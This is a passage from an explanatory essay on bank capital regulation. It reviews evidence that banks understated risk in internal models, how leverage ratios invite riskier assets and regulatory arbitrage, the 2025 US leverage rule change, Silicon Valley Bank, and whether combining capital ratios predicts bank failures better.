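In words, the risk weight is the share lost in a default, times the extra defaults in a terrible year, times an allowance for maturity, times 12.5, which is again the reciprocal of 8%. The next table shows the calculation for a loan to a large company with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

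| | Estimate of 1% | Estimate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the economy (*R*) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in the very bad year (*p**) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting *p* | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Times the 45% loss given default | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor (*m*) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital needed per 100 lent | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

These results agree with the Basel Committee's table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which gives 92.32% and 69.61%. The bank halves its estimate and needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan. The requirement is also proportional to the loss given default, so cutting that estimate from 45% to 36% would reduce the requirement by a fifth.

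The formula is steepest for safe borrowers. Lowering the estimated default probability from 1% to 0.5% takes 23 percentage points off the risk weight, but lowering it from 3% to 2.5% takes off only 6. Errors are also hardest to detect among safe borrowers, because so few of them default. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans with a true default probability of 0.1% and reports 0.05%, which cuts its requirement by about a third. If defaults are independent, the bank will see no defaults in 37% of years and one in another 37%, and neither outcome would give a supervisor much reason to doubt the estimate.

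### The German loan records

The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 let Behn and colleagues compare loans under the two systems within the same banks. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted internal models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Each bank divided its lending into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, and moved them to the new approach one at a time as supervisors approved the models. A bank could not choose individual loans to move. The process took years because a bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years before approval, and supervisors had a queue of models to examine.

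Banks also had to report default estimates for the portfolios that had not yet moved to internal models. Those estimates had no effect on capital requirements, because the loans were still under the standardised approach, which gave the unsecured part of a company loan a fixed risk weight of 100%. They therefore give an idea of what banks estimated when a low number would not reduce their requirements. The researchers used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012.

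| Company loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Waiting for approval | Under an approved model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Actual default rate | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Average risk weight under the Basel formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Estimates that determined capital were too low by 0.83 percentage points on average, while those that did not affect capital were slightly too high. The 2015 version of the study put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The downturn at the start of the period can't explain the difference, since it affected both groups. Estimates for approved portfolios were too low in all five years, including the recovery, while those for portfolios still waiting for approval were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

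The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, however, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one bank's loan under an approved model and the other's not. German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of a company's loans, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital requirement. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital required for 100 of unsecured lending from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09.

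This comparison is the study's best evidence that the rule itself affected the estimates, because nothing about the borrower can explain the gap. The default rates in the table suggest which bank was right, which the comparison alone could not show.

Behn and colleagues calculate that if banks had used actual default rates in the formula, their requirement for the unsecured part of the loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the formula requires an average over good and bad years and the period included a downturn. About €24 billion of the increase comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default probabilities. Banks estimated an average probability of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% defaulted.

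Some of that ninefold gap would have appeared even with honest estimates, because estimates that are too low by chance tend to end up in the bottom group. But chance errors should also make estimates in the top group too high. Defaults there instead exceeded the estimates by a factor of about 1.2, so chance errors can't be the whole explanation.

The biggest banks gained most from the new approach. Those that adopted models had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the rest. The smaller banks had too few loans to justify the cost of building and certifying models. After the reform, the banks with models increased their lending to companies by about 9% relative to the others. Their lending grew most to companies with low estimated risk, as the Basel Committee had hoped, but these were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most. The extra loans may have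 helped borrowers, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the loss of safety.

### Evidence from other countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tracked each bank's average risk weight, rather than the weights on individual loans, at 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, its average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of about 51.5%. For a typical bank, this raised the risk-weighted ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

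Basel II was meant to reward banks for adopting internal models, so a fall in risk weights after a model's approval doesn't prove manipulation. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations: banks moved into safer assets, the models measured risk better, the models were wrong by accident, or banks chose assumptions that gave low risk weights. They think the last is partly responsible, because the fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries where one supervisor had to watch many banks using internal models. It was smaller in countries with strong rules on external audit.

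Their results for banks that later failed or needed a rescue are more worrying. As these banks neared failure or rescue, the average risk weight rose, as it should, at those without approved models but not at those with them. It fell at the weakly capitalized banks with approved models.

Still, this study is weaker than the German one because it can't compare loans within the same bank, and only some of the banks published a breakdown of their lending. When the researchers used that breakdown to check whether banks had simply moved into safer loans, their sample shrank to 148 annual observations and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, although it remained for weakly capitalized banks. In VoxEU's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, Mariathasan and Merrouche describe the work as a first step towards telling accidental underestimates from strategic ones.

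*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examines syndicated loans in the United States, in which several banks lend together to one borrower. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's risk, so the estimates can be compared. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. Permanent differences between banks, such as some always being both optimistic and short of capital, do not fully explain the pattern, because it held after controlling for them.

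In an earlier version of their paper, Plosser and Santos estimated that the difference in default probability was up to one percentage point across a portfolio. That could raise the Tier 1 capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%, for example from 9% to 12%. These are the largest differences they found, and a typical bank would gain less.

Trading models are easier to check than loan models because their forecasts can be tested every day. A bank's 99% daily value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days in a 250-day trading year. A bank whose losses exceed it on ten days has almost certainly understated its risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used this check in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* and found that banks' losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk more often after their capital had fallen.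 Behn and colleagues cite the study as confirming their own results in a different setting.

Supervisors have also tested models by giving several banks the same hypothetical portfolio. Because the assets are identical, any difference in the results must come from the banks' data, methods and assumptions, or from their national supervisors' requirements. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2010 and got a wide range of capital requirements. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that modelling choices considerably affected risk weights, and that banks' estimates varied widely even for the same exposures.

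These exercises show that a risk-weighted ratio of 10% can mean different things at two banks. But hypothetical borrowers never default, so nobody can tell which bank's answer was right. The banks also know that a supervisor is comparing them, so they may be more careful than usual.

### Deliberate under-reporting and honest error

Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower's risk because they have different customers and histories, and one may know a company much better than another. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low, so most of the spread looks more like noise than a general effort to hold less capital.

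Even random errors in banks' estimates can lower requirements, because the formula's risk weights rise more slowly as default probability increases. Suppose a company's true default probability is 0.5%, and half of its lenders estimate 0.25% while the other half estimate 0.75%. The estimates are right on average, but their risk weights are 49.5% and 82.8%, which average 66.1%, about 5% below the correct 69.6%. Competition can make this worse through what economists call the winner's curse. The bank with the most optimistic estimate may offer the cheapest loan and win the business, which would make the estimates attached to actual loans too low even if every bank did its best.

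The winner's curse fits one of the German findings fairly well. Behn and colleagues found that banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and that the problem was concentrated in new loans. Approved models underestimated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. One would expect this if banks were unknowingly attracting customers whose risk their models underestimated, but also if they left out unfavourable soft information about new borrowers, for whom a supervisor had no earlier estimate to compare.

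Interest rates help separate these explanations. A bank that believed its low estimate should charge a low rate, but banks charged more for loans under approved models, even to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the people who set prices knew about risks missing from the regulatory estimate. Plosser and Santos found something similar in America, where the estimates of banks with little capital explained their loan prices less well.

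I find the evidence from interest rates persuasive but not conclusive. The German register doesn't record the rates, so the researchers inferred them from loan balances and companies' total interest payments, and did so for only about 12,000 observations. A bank might also charge more because the borrower had few alternatives.

The link with banks' capital is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because random error would not vary with a bank's need for capital. In both Germany and America, banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. German banks that depended more on lending for their income did the same. Among the German banks with models, however, the larger ones understated risk less, so the most sophisticated banks were not necessarily the worst offenders.

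A bank's risk estimates can be biased in the direction of its incentives without anyone lying. Suppose its analysts build five defensible models of a borrower whose true default probability is 1%, and each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the bank submits the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.77%, and the bank's capital requirement will be about a tenth too low. A supervisor who reviewed the chosen model would find nothing wrong with it. Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing banks of outright fraud, and a process like this would be enough to produce much of what they found.

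The German and American loan studies can distinguish a bias that follows incentives from random error because they compare estimates for the same borrower. To do the same with the hypothetical portfolios, researchers would also have to relate each bank's answers to its need for capital. None of the studies observed what bankers intended.

### What the models did well, and what supervisors could correct

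The German models that supervisors had approved ranked borrowers slightly better than those still awaiting approval, meaning they were better at giving higher default probabilities to companies that went on to default. A bank that ranks its borrowers well can price loans better and notice trouble sooner, whatever it reports to its regulator. But the capital requirement depends on the level of the estimates, and a model can rank borrowers perfectly while understating the risk of every one of them.

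The system also required banks to test their models every year and adjust them if defaults did not match the estimates. The Basel Committee chose its one-in-a-thousand standard partly to leave room for errors in banks' estimates. That margin helps with modest errors, but banks with a reason to report low estimates can use it up.

Behn and colleagues suggest several reasons why supervisors missed a bias that looks large in hindsight. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, and each had too few defaults to provide strong evidence of bias, whereas the researchers could pool nearly 300,000 observations. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on the loans. Some may have been too close to the banks, but the study has no direct evidence of that.

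Later reviews corrected some of the problem. In 2013 the European Central Bank checked the value of loans at 25 German banks, though not the banks' models. The banks then had to raise their provisions for losses on company loans by about €3 billion, or 0.5% of those loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks with more of their lending under models, but the correlation was modest, at 0.33. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a Targeted Review of Internal Models, which involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Supervisors can challenge banks' models, but this review began ten years after Germany introduced them and needed far more people than checking a leverage ratio would.

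Supervisors could instead build the models themselves, which would stop banks from choosing the most convenient one. Behn and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because Goodhart's law would also apply to the official model. If that model understated the risk of lending to property developers, for example, banks could report every figure truthfully and still save capital by lending more to developers.

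## How simple capital rules fail

Under a simple capital rule, a bank has no model to adjust in its own favour, but it still decides which assets to buy and sell and which businesses to leave. Those decisions can weaken the rule even when every bank calculates its ratio honestly.

### Riskier assets for the same capital

Suppose a bank must keep a leverage ratio of at least 5% and has 5 of unused capital. It can make one loan of 100, to either a safe borrower or a risky one. The risky loan earns more, even after average losses, because lenders want extra income for bearing risk. The table uses invented figures to compare the two loans under this rule and under a risk-weighted minimum of 10%.

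| | Safe loan of 100 | Risky loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit after funding costs and average losses | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Risk weight | 20% | 100% |
| Capital needed under the leverage ratio | 5 | 5 |
| Return on that capital | 8% | 24% |
| Capital needed under the risk-weighted ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Return on that capital | 20% | 12% |

Under the leverage ratio, both loans require the same amount of capital, so the risky one is three times as profitable for the owners. The safe loan is more profitable under the risk-weighted ratio, because a given amount of capital supports five times as much safe lending as risky lending.

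Most large banks now face both rules and must meet whichever one requires more:

capital required = the larger of (5% × total assets) and (10% × risk-weighted assets)

With these minimums, the leverage ratio is stricter for any bank whose average risk weight is below 50% (5% divided by 10%). For a bank with assets of 1,000 and an average risk weight of 30%, the risk-weighted rule requires capital of 30 and the leverage rule requires 50. The bank can replace 250 of safe loans with risky ones before the risk-weighted requirement also reaches 50, after which any further swap requires more capital.

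That ceiling makes a big difference to safety. Suppose losses are proportional to risk weights. Without the leverage rule, the bank has capital of 30 and fails when its risky loans lose 10%. With the rule, it has capital of 50, and if it swaps as many loans as it can, it still fails when risky loans lose 10%. If it swaps fewer, it is safer. And if safe loans turn out to lose as much as risky ones, it can survive losses of 5% instead of 3%. So adding a leverage rule to accurate risk weights shouldn't make a bank weaker. There is no such ceiling under a leverage rule alone, or on swaps between loans with the same risk weight.

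Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in which a rare shock hits safe and risky assets together. They then tested it on European Union banks from 2005 to 2014. After the Basel Committee announced its leverage ratio at the end of 2009, the average risk weight at banks that were then below the proposed 3% minimum rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than it otherwise would have.

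Acosta Smith and colleagues estimated how the extra capital and the extra risk each affected a bank's probability of distress. For banks with low leverage ratios, the benefit of raising the ratio was about ten times as large as the harm from riskier assets. They then simulated minimum leverage ratios of 3, 4 and 5%, and distress became less likely in every case, even when they tripled the estimated increase in risk.

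The fall in distress comes from a simulation, though, not from observations after a rule took effect. Weakly capitalized banks were also under pressure to change after the crisis, with or without a leverage ratio. And average risk weights may understate the added risk at banks that calculated them with their own models. The result has a wide margin for such errors.

For a long time, there was little American evidence on whether a leverage rule leads banks to take more risk. Herring reports that many banks responded to the rule in the early 1980s by buying riskier assets, but the only statistical test from the period did not confirm this. According to *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018), Furlong compared 24 banks that fell short of the 1981 requirement with 75 that met it and found no significant difference in how their risk changed up to 1986.

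Choi and colleagues ran a better test using the supplementary leverage ratio, the American version of Basel III's leverage ratio, which applies only to the largest banks. They compared the 15 banks it covered with the 18 next largest, before and after regulators settled its details in September 2014. The covered banks did not move into riskier loans, but the average yield on their securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the smaller banks, which suggests they were buying riskier securities.

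Yields rose about as much at banks with plenty of room under the new limit as at those close to it, which is odd if the limit caused the rise. The researchers found more convincing evidence when they compared different banks' holdings of the same security. The banks closest to the limit increased their holdings of high-yielding securities by about 8% relative to the smaller banks, while banks with more room did not.

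The banks closest to the limit also raised their leverage ratios by 1.26 percentage points relative to the smaller banks. Two of five measures of default risk, including the price of insurance against a bank's default, rose at the covered banks relative to the others. The remaining three measures did not change significantly. Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule limited borrowing without clearly making the banks safer.

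British banks seem to have responded better. *Bank of England working paper*, from the trade publication Finadium, summarizes a study in which banks subject to the British leverage ratio did not increase the risk of their assets and slightly reduced their borrowing. The cost of insuring their debt also fell relative to other banks. So the incentive to take more risk is real, but where a risk-weighted rule also applied, the incentive's measured effects were small, and the extra capital at least partly offset them.

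### Selling good loans and keeping weak ones

Basel I created a similar problem by requiring banks to hold 8 in capital for every 100 they lent to almost any private company. A flat requirement like this can be too high or too low for nearly every individual loan, even if it is right on average.

Suppose a bank has 500 of good loans, whose risk warrants capital of 3 per 100, and 500 of weak loans, whose risk warrants 13 per 100. The rule requires 8 per 100 on both, or 80 in total, which equals the 15 + 65 that the loans warrant. The bank then sells the good loans, because the rule requires more capital for them than their risk justifies. Its requirement falls to 40, but the remaining loans warrant 65. If it uses the proceeds to make more weak loans, its requirement and risk-weighted ratio return to where they started, but its loans now warrant 130.

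Securitisation made such sales easier. A bank transfers a pool of loans to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. If the bank really passes on the risk, the sale can benefit everyone involved, since investors get an asset they want and the bank can lend again.

But a bank could also sell the loans and keep most of the risk. To attract investors, it might agree to bear the first 5 of losses on a pool of 100. If losses rarely exceed 5, the bank still bears nearly all of the risk. It needed capital of 8 before the sale, but now needs only 0.4 if its supervisor treats the retained piece as an ordinary asset with a weight of 100%. American regulators came to require capital equal to the whole retained piece, but that is only 5, so the bank still needs 3 less than before.

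Banks could also do this with short-term promises of credit. Basel I required no capital for a promise to lend for a year or less. Banks set up companies called conduits, which bought loans and securities with money borrowed for weeks or months at a time. The banks promised to provide the money if other lenders stopped. They often limited this promise to 364 days and renewed it each year.

In August 2007, investors stopped lending to many conduits, and banks had to fund assets that had not counted in their ratios. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez whose title describes the problem, *Securitization without risk transfer*. Choi and colleagues also cite work by Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that only some banks issued low-quality capital to get around risk-weighted requirements.

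A leverage ratio that counts only assets on the balance sheet, like the American one of the 1980s, doesn't prevent any of this. More risk weights would narrow the gap between good and weak loans within each category, but the German loan records show what can happen when banks make the finer distinctions themselves.

### Business that moves outside the banks

A bank can also respond to a rule by doing less of the business that the rule makes expensive. If customers still want the service, other firms may provide it, and those firms may be less reliable in a crisis.

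The corporate bond market is a well-documented example. An investor who wants to sell a bond usually sells it to a dealer, often one owned by a bank, and the dealer holds the bond until it finds a buyer. Risk-weighted rules already made it expensive for dealers to hold bonds from weak companies. The leverage ratio mainly raised the cost of holding investment-grade bonds, which are issued by companies with good credit ratings.

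Giannetti, Jotikasthira and colleagues (2025), in *Intermediary Balance Sheet Constraints, Bond Mutual Funds' Strategies, and Bond Returns*, studied who took over some of this work. About a quarter of the 1,167 mutual funds in their 2010 to 2019 data tended to buy bonds when dealers' bond inventories were building up. The researchers then looked at the last month of each quarter, when banks report their ratios and dealers are least willing to hold more bonds.

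From 2015, when banks began to publish their leverage ratios, these funds bought more investment-grade bonds at quarter ends. They concentrated on bonds that dealers subject to the leverage ratio had been accumulating, and bought an amount equal to about 9% of the dealers' average holdings of those bonds. These purchases earned good returns over the following month. There was no similar change for bonds from weaker companies, as one would expect if the leverage ratio was the cause.

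Mutual funds let their investors withdraw money at short notice, and a fund that is paying out withdrawals can't buy bonds, so this change of supplier looks harmless only in normal times. After 2015, in months when these funds had large outflows, the bonds that depended on them returned 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points less than other investment-grade bonds. One measure of the cost of trading them rose by about 11% of its average. Neither effect was present before 2015.

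The pandemic brought a much harsher test in March 2020, when investors withdrew record amounts from bond funds. Prices fell and trading conditions worsened across the market, but Giannetti and colleagues found greater damage among investment-grade bonds held by dealers subject to the leverage ratio. Their analysis accounted for forced sales by funds, so the dealers' reduced buying seems to have done additional harm. Still, dealers choose which bonds to hold, so those bonds may have differed from others in ways that also affected the results. Comparing similar bonds, as the researchers also did for the years before 2020, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

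Lending has also moved out of banks. In *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira describe how private credit funds increasingly finance company buyouts, with money from investors such as life insurers and pension funds. The credit funds are outside the bank rules but borrow from banks, so some of the risk can return to the banks. The study also found that strict but simple new rules reduced risk in the financial system only briefly.

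Complex rules can also drive business away, as Gai, Kemp and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation*. But a leverage ratio in particular drives out the lowest-earning assets first, which are usually the safest, because it requires the same amount of capital against every asset.

### US Treasuries and the 2025 rule

Trading in US government bonds, or Treasuries, is the most important case. Treasuries have a risk weight of zero, so only the leverage ratio requires banks to hold capital against them. If a bank must hold $5 of capital for every $100 of assets and wants a 10% return on that capital, each asset must earn at least 0.5% a year after costs. A company loan may earn that much, but a dealer that earns 0.1% on its Treasuries gets a return of only 2% on the capital they require.

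In March 2020, trading in Treasuries worsened quickly, and the main dealers were reluctant to hold more of them. The Federal Reserve responded by temporarily excluding Treasuries and banks' deposits at the central bank from the supplementary leverage ratio, according to the Federal Register's notice of the later rule change, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025). The exclusion ended in March 2021.

In November 2025, American regulators permanently relaxed the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, a stricter version of the leverage ratio for the country's largest banks. The new requirement depends partly on a surcharge, the extra risk-weighted capital a bank must have because its failure would do widespread damage. The estimates in the table come from a Federal Reserve staff memo, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025), and Barr's *Statement on Enhanced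 Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025).

| | Parent companies | Their bank subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Old leverage requirement | 5% | 6% |
| New leverage requirement | 3% plus half the surcharge | 3% plus half the surcharge, but at most 4% |
| Fall in total required capital | $13 billion (1.4%) | $219 billion (28%) |

The new standards took effect on April 1, 2026, although banks could adopt them from January. The requirement for parent companies falls so little because they must still meet their risk-weighted requirements, which are now stricter than the leverage rule. If only the leverage rule applied, Barr notes, the requirement would fall by about $209 billion.

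The regulators argued that a leverage ratio works best as a backstop, rather than as the strictest requirement a bank faces, because of its effect on incentives. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, supported the change but also wanted to exclude Treasuries and central bank deposits permanently, partly because other rules require banks to hold them. The regulators declined so that the ratio would still treat all assets equally.

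The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule by five votes to two, as Roland (2025) reported in *Large banks relieved of some capital requirements by US regulators*. Michael Barr, one of the dissenters, doubted that it would help the Treasury market. Most of the banks' Treasury trading happens in their dealer companies, but most of the reduction in required capital is in their deposit-taking subsidiaries. Banks could also pay the freed capital to shareholders or use it for more profitable business. In turbulent markets, they would probably still cut back because of their own risk models.

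Barr also objected that the new standard is harder for outsiders to follow, because it ties a fairly simple ratio to the surcharge calculation. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, the other dissenter, Cook (2025), had some sympathy for the change at parent companies but not for the 28% cut at their banks. The regulators expect almost all of that capital to stay within each group, but Cook doubted that a group could quickly move money from a foreign subsidiary, for example, to its American bank if both were losing money.

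Barr and Cook make a good case about the size of the cut at the subsidiaries. The regulators' point about incentives is also sound, and the American and bond-fund studies support it. But we can't infer from it how much of the freed capital will go into Treasury trading.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Federal Reserve staff acknowledged a drawback of the new rule. It lets banks borrow more to buy bonds that have a risk weight of zero but still carry some risk, such as the risk that interest rates rise. If a bank pays 100 for a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 a year, and market rates then rise to 4%, the bond's price falls to about 80, even if the government is certain to repay it.

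Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023 after making this kind of bet on a large scale. Its parent company's accounts for the end of 2022 showed assets of about $212 billion and a leverage ratio of about 8%, twice the 4% minimum. Its risk-weighted ratios were also well above their minimums. But the bank held bonds recorded at $91 billion that had a market value of only $76 billion. This $15 billion loss was almost as large as the owners' stake of $16 billion.

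Neither ratio included that loss. Accounting rules allow a bank to record a bond at its original cost if the bank intends to hold it until repayment. The risk weights measured the chance that borrowers would default, which was very low for these bonds because most were mortgage securities backed by government-sponsored agencies. The leverage ratio counted the bonds in full, but at the same recorded value. Frightened depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the bank could not hold its bonds until repayment.

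More risk weights of the same kind would not have helped, nor would a modest increase in the leverage minimum, which the bank already exceeded by a wide margin. But anyone could have found the problem by subtracting 15 from 16, because the market values were in the published accounts. A leverage ratio based on market prices would have been close to zero, although such a ratio would also make every bank's capital rise and fall with interest rates.

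Barr also uses the case to question one of the regulators' arguments for the 2025 cut, that parent companies will support their banks. Silicon Valley Bank's parent failed without supporting its bank.

### What a simple rule needs

A leverage ratio has no effect unless it is high enough to bind at least some banks, but those banks then have an incentive to take more risk. Regulators can limit this risk-taking by raising the risk-weighted minimum instead of lowering the leverage ratio, as one commenter on the 2025 rule proposed. The bank in the earlier example had assets of 1,000 and an average risk weight of 30%. If the risk-weighted minimum were 15% instead of 10%, the bank would still have capital of 50, but it could replace only about 42 of safe loans with risky ones before needing more, compared with 250. The drawback is that wherever the risk-weighted rule was the stricter one, loans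 to risky borrowers, including useful loans, would need 50% more capital.

The rule must also cover promises and conduits, as well as assets on the balance sheet. Extending it to other kinds of firm is harder. A typical bond fund has little debt, so a leverage ratio would hardly restrain it. The fund is vulnerable because investors can withdraw their money quickly, and that risk calls for a different rule.

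Finally, the measure must be hard for banks to manipulate. If regulators check a ratio only on the last day of the quarter, banks have an incentive to shrink their balance sheets for that day. British regulators switched to a quarterly average in 2017, and American regulators were already using one, but Giannetti and colleagues note that dealers subject to averages still reduce their bond holdings at quarter ends.

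Banks can also buy assets with borrowing already built into them, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Why Banking Leverage Requirements Are Not Enough* (2017) points out. Suppose a bank pays 10 for a security that bears the first 10 of losses on a pool of loans worth 200. The security adds only 10 to the denominator of the leverage ratio, but a 5% loss on the pool makes it worthless. Regulators need special definitions of the denominator to catch cases like this. The supplementary leverage ratio already treats derivatives, loans backed by securities, and promises of credit separately, so even this simple ratio needs some complicated rules.

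## Whether simple and complex rules work better together

A bank can meet the leverage ratio while buying riskier assets, and it can meet the risk-weighted ratio by reporting less risk than it has. If regulators use both, a bank that gets around one may still fail the other. Using both is worth the extra complexity only if doing so identifies weak banks that a single ratio would miss, or makes the rules harder to evade.

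### Three ratios and 76 banks

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested combinations of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and Basel III's net stable funding ratio on 76 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets in 2006. The net stable funding ratio is a bank's stable funding, such as deposits and long-term debt, as a percentage of the amount it needs to support its assets for a year.

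A test on one ratio predicts that a bank will fail if the ratio is below a threshold. The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. The combined test flags a bank if any of the three ratios is below its threshold. For every hit rate from 5 to 95%, the researchers looked for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms.

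At hit rates below 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as the combination, and both did better than either of the other ratios alone. At higher hit rates, the combination did best. It also needed lower thresholds, as these figures for catching 85% of the failures show.

| Threshold for an 85% hit rate | Ratio used alone | Ratio used in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
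| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Three invented banks show how adding a funding threshold to a leverage threshold can prevent a false alarm. One failed bank had a leverage ratio of 4% and plenty of stable funding. Another had a leverage ratio of 4.9% but a funding ratio of only 70%. A test that uses leverage alone needs a threshold above 4.9% to flag both, so it also flags a well-funded survivor at 4.5%. The combined thresholds flag both failed banks but not the survivor.

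Combining simple and complex rules matters most to a regulator who would rather flag several healthy banks than miss a failing one. Buckmann and colleagues think regulators should prefer this, because the failure of a large bank harms society far more than unnecessary scrutiny does. That is reasonable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but when the threshold is a legal minimum, a false alarm forces a healthy bank to raise capital or shrink.

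Some of the advantage is also automatic. Setting two of the three thresholds near zero turns the combined test into a test of one ratio, so on the data used for fitting, the combination can't do worse than the best single ratio. The high hit rates depend on very few banks. If failures were as common as in the sample of Aikman and colleagues, where 42 of 116 banks failed, about 28 of these 76 failed, and raising the hit rate from 80% to 95% means catching about four more. The results broadly held with ratios from 2005, but those ratios come from the run-up to the same crisis.

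The difference between regions is a better argument for using both capital ratios. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio predicted it better in the rest of the world. Buckmann and colleagues note that Goodhart's law would predict this, although the regions' banks may also have faced different risks. If a regulator relies on one ratio, banks may learn to satisfy it without becoming safer. But no country enforced all three ratios before 2008, so the data can't show how well they would predict failures together once banks were targeting all three.

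### How much each rule should bind

American regulators cut the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio in 2025 to make it a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. The blog Money and Banking had called that goal misplaced and argued that the leverage ratio should complement those rules instead.

The thresholds from the 76 banks support the blog's view. Assuming that both ratios count the same capital, a leverage threshold of 4.15% requires more capital than a risk-weighted threshold of 5.52% for any bank whose average risk weight is below 75% (4.15 divided by 5.52). Large banks' average risk weight was about 50% at the time, so in the best combination the leverage ratio would have been the stricter requirement for most of them, rather than a backstop. However, these thresholds predict failures among banks that mostly had no leverage requirement, and a requirement that strict would have given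 many banks a reason to buy riskier assets.

In *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation* (2017), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues propose merging overlapping capital requirements into one wherever possible. They object that under several requirements, banks doing the same business can be bound by different ones. In the earlier example of a safe loan of 100, a bank needs capital of 5 if the leverage rule is stricter for it, but only 2 if the risk-weighted rule is. The second bank can offer a lower interest rate even if the first knows the borrower better.

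Overlapping rules can also interfere with one another. The capital surcharge for the largest American banks depends partly on their short-term borrowing from markets divided by their risk-weighted assets. A bank with short-term borrowing of 200 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 scores 20%. If it moves into riskier assets and its risk-weighted assets rise to 1,250, its score falls to 16%, which lowers its surcharge. A staff member pointed out this incentive in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), and the board has proposed removing the denominator.

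Greenwood and colleagues expect banks to game whatever rule remains, and would let regulators respond to each case as it arises instead of writing more rules. This puts a lot of trust in supervisors, who took years to notice that German banks were underestimating defaults. A single requirement would also remove the protection a second ratio provides when the first is wrong.

### Strict and complex rules in 21 countries

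Combining three ratios makes regulation only a little more complex. Ellis and colleagues go further and present evidence that complexity itself makes strict rules work better. They studied regulatory changes from 1995 to 2025 in 21 countries, nearly all of them advanced economies.

The scores come from a language model that compared short descriptions of the changes, two at a time. It judged which was stricter and, in separate comparisons, which added more complexity. Repeated comparisons produced a ranking, much as match results rank chess players. Complexity here means the work a change creates for banks, for example by adding exceptions, new quantities to track or coordination between subsidiaries.

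The researchers then looked at what happened to SRISK, an estimate of how much new capital a country's listed financial firms would need after a crash. It assumes the stock market falls by 40% over six months and each firm then needs capital worth 8% of its assets. Suppose a bank has debts of 920 and a stock market value of 80, and its past price movements suggest that its shares would halve in such a crash. The bank would then be worth 40 and have assets of 960. It would need capital of 76.8, which is 36.8 more than it would have. The national figure is the sum of these shortfalls. SRISK has no risk weights, so it is close to a leverage ratio calculated at market prices after an imagined crash.

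The next table shows the study's main estimates converted into percentages. A change counts as strict or complex if it is above the median on that measure.

| Type of tightening | Average change in SRISK over two years | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and complex | −33% | −49% to −11% |
| Strict and simple | −17% | −35% to +12% |
| Mild and complex | −13% | −29% to +6% |
| Mild and simple | +2% | −18% to +25% |

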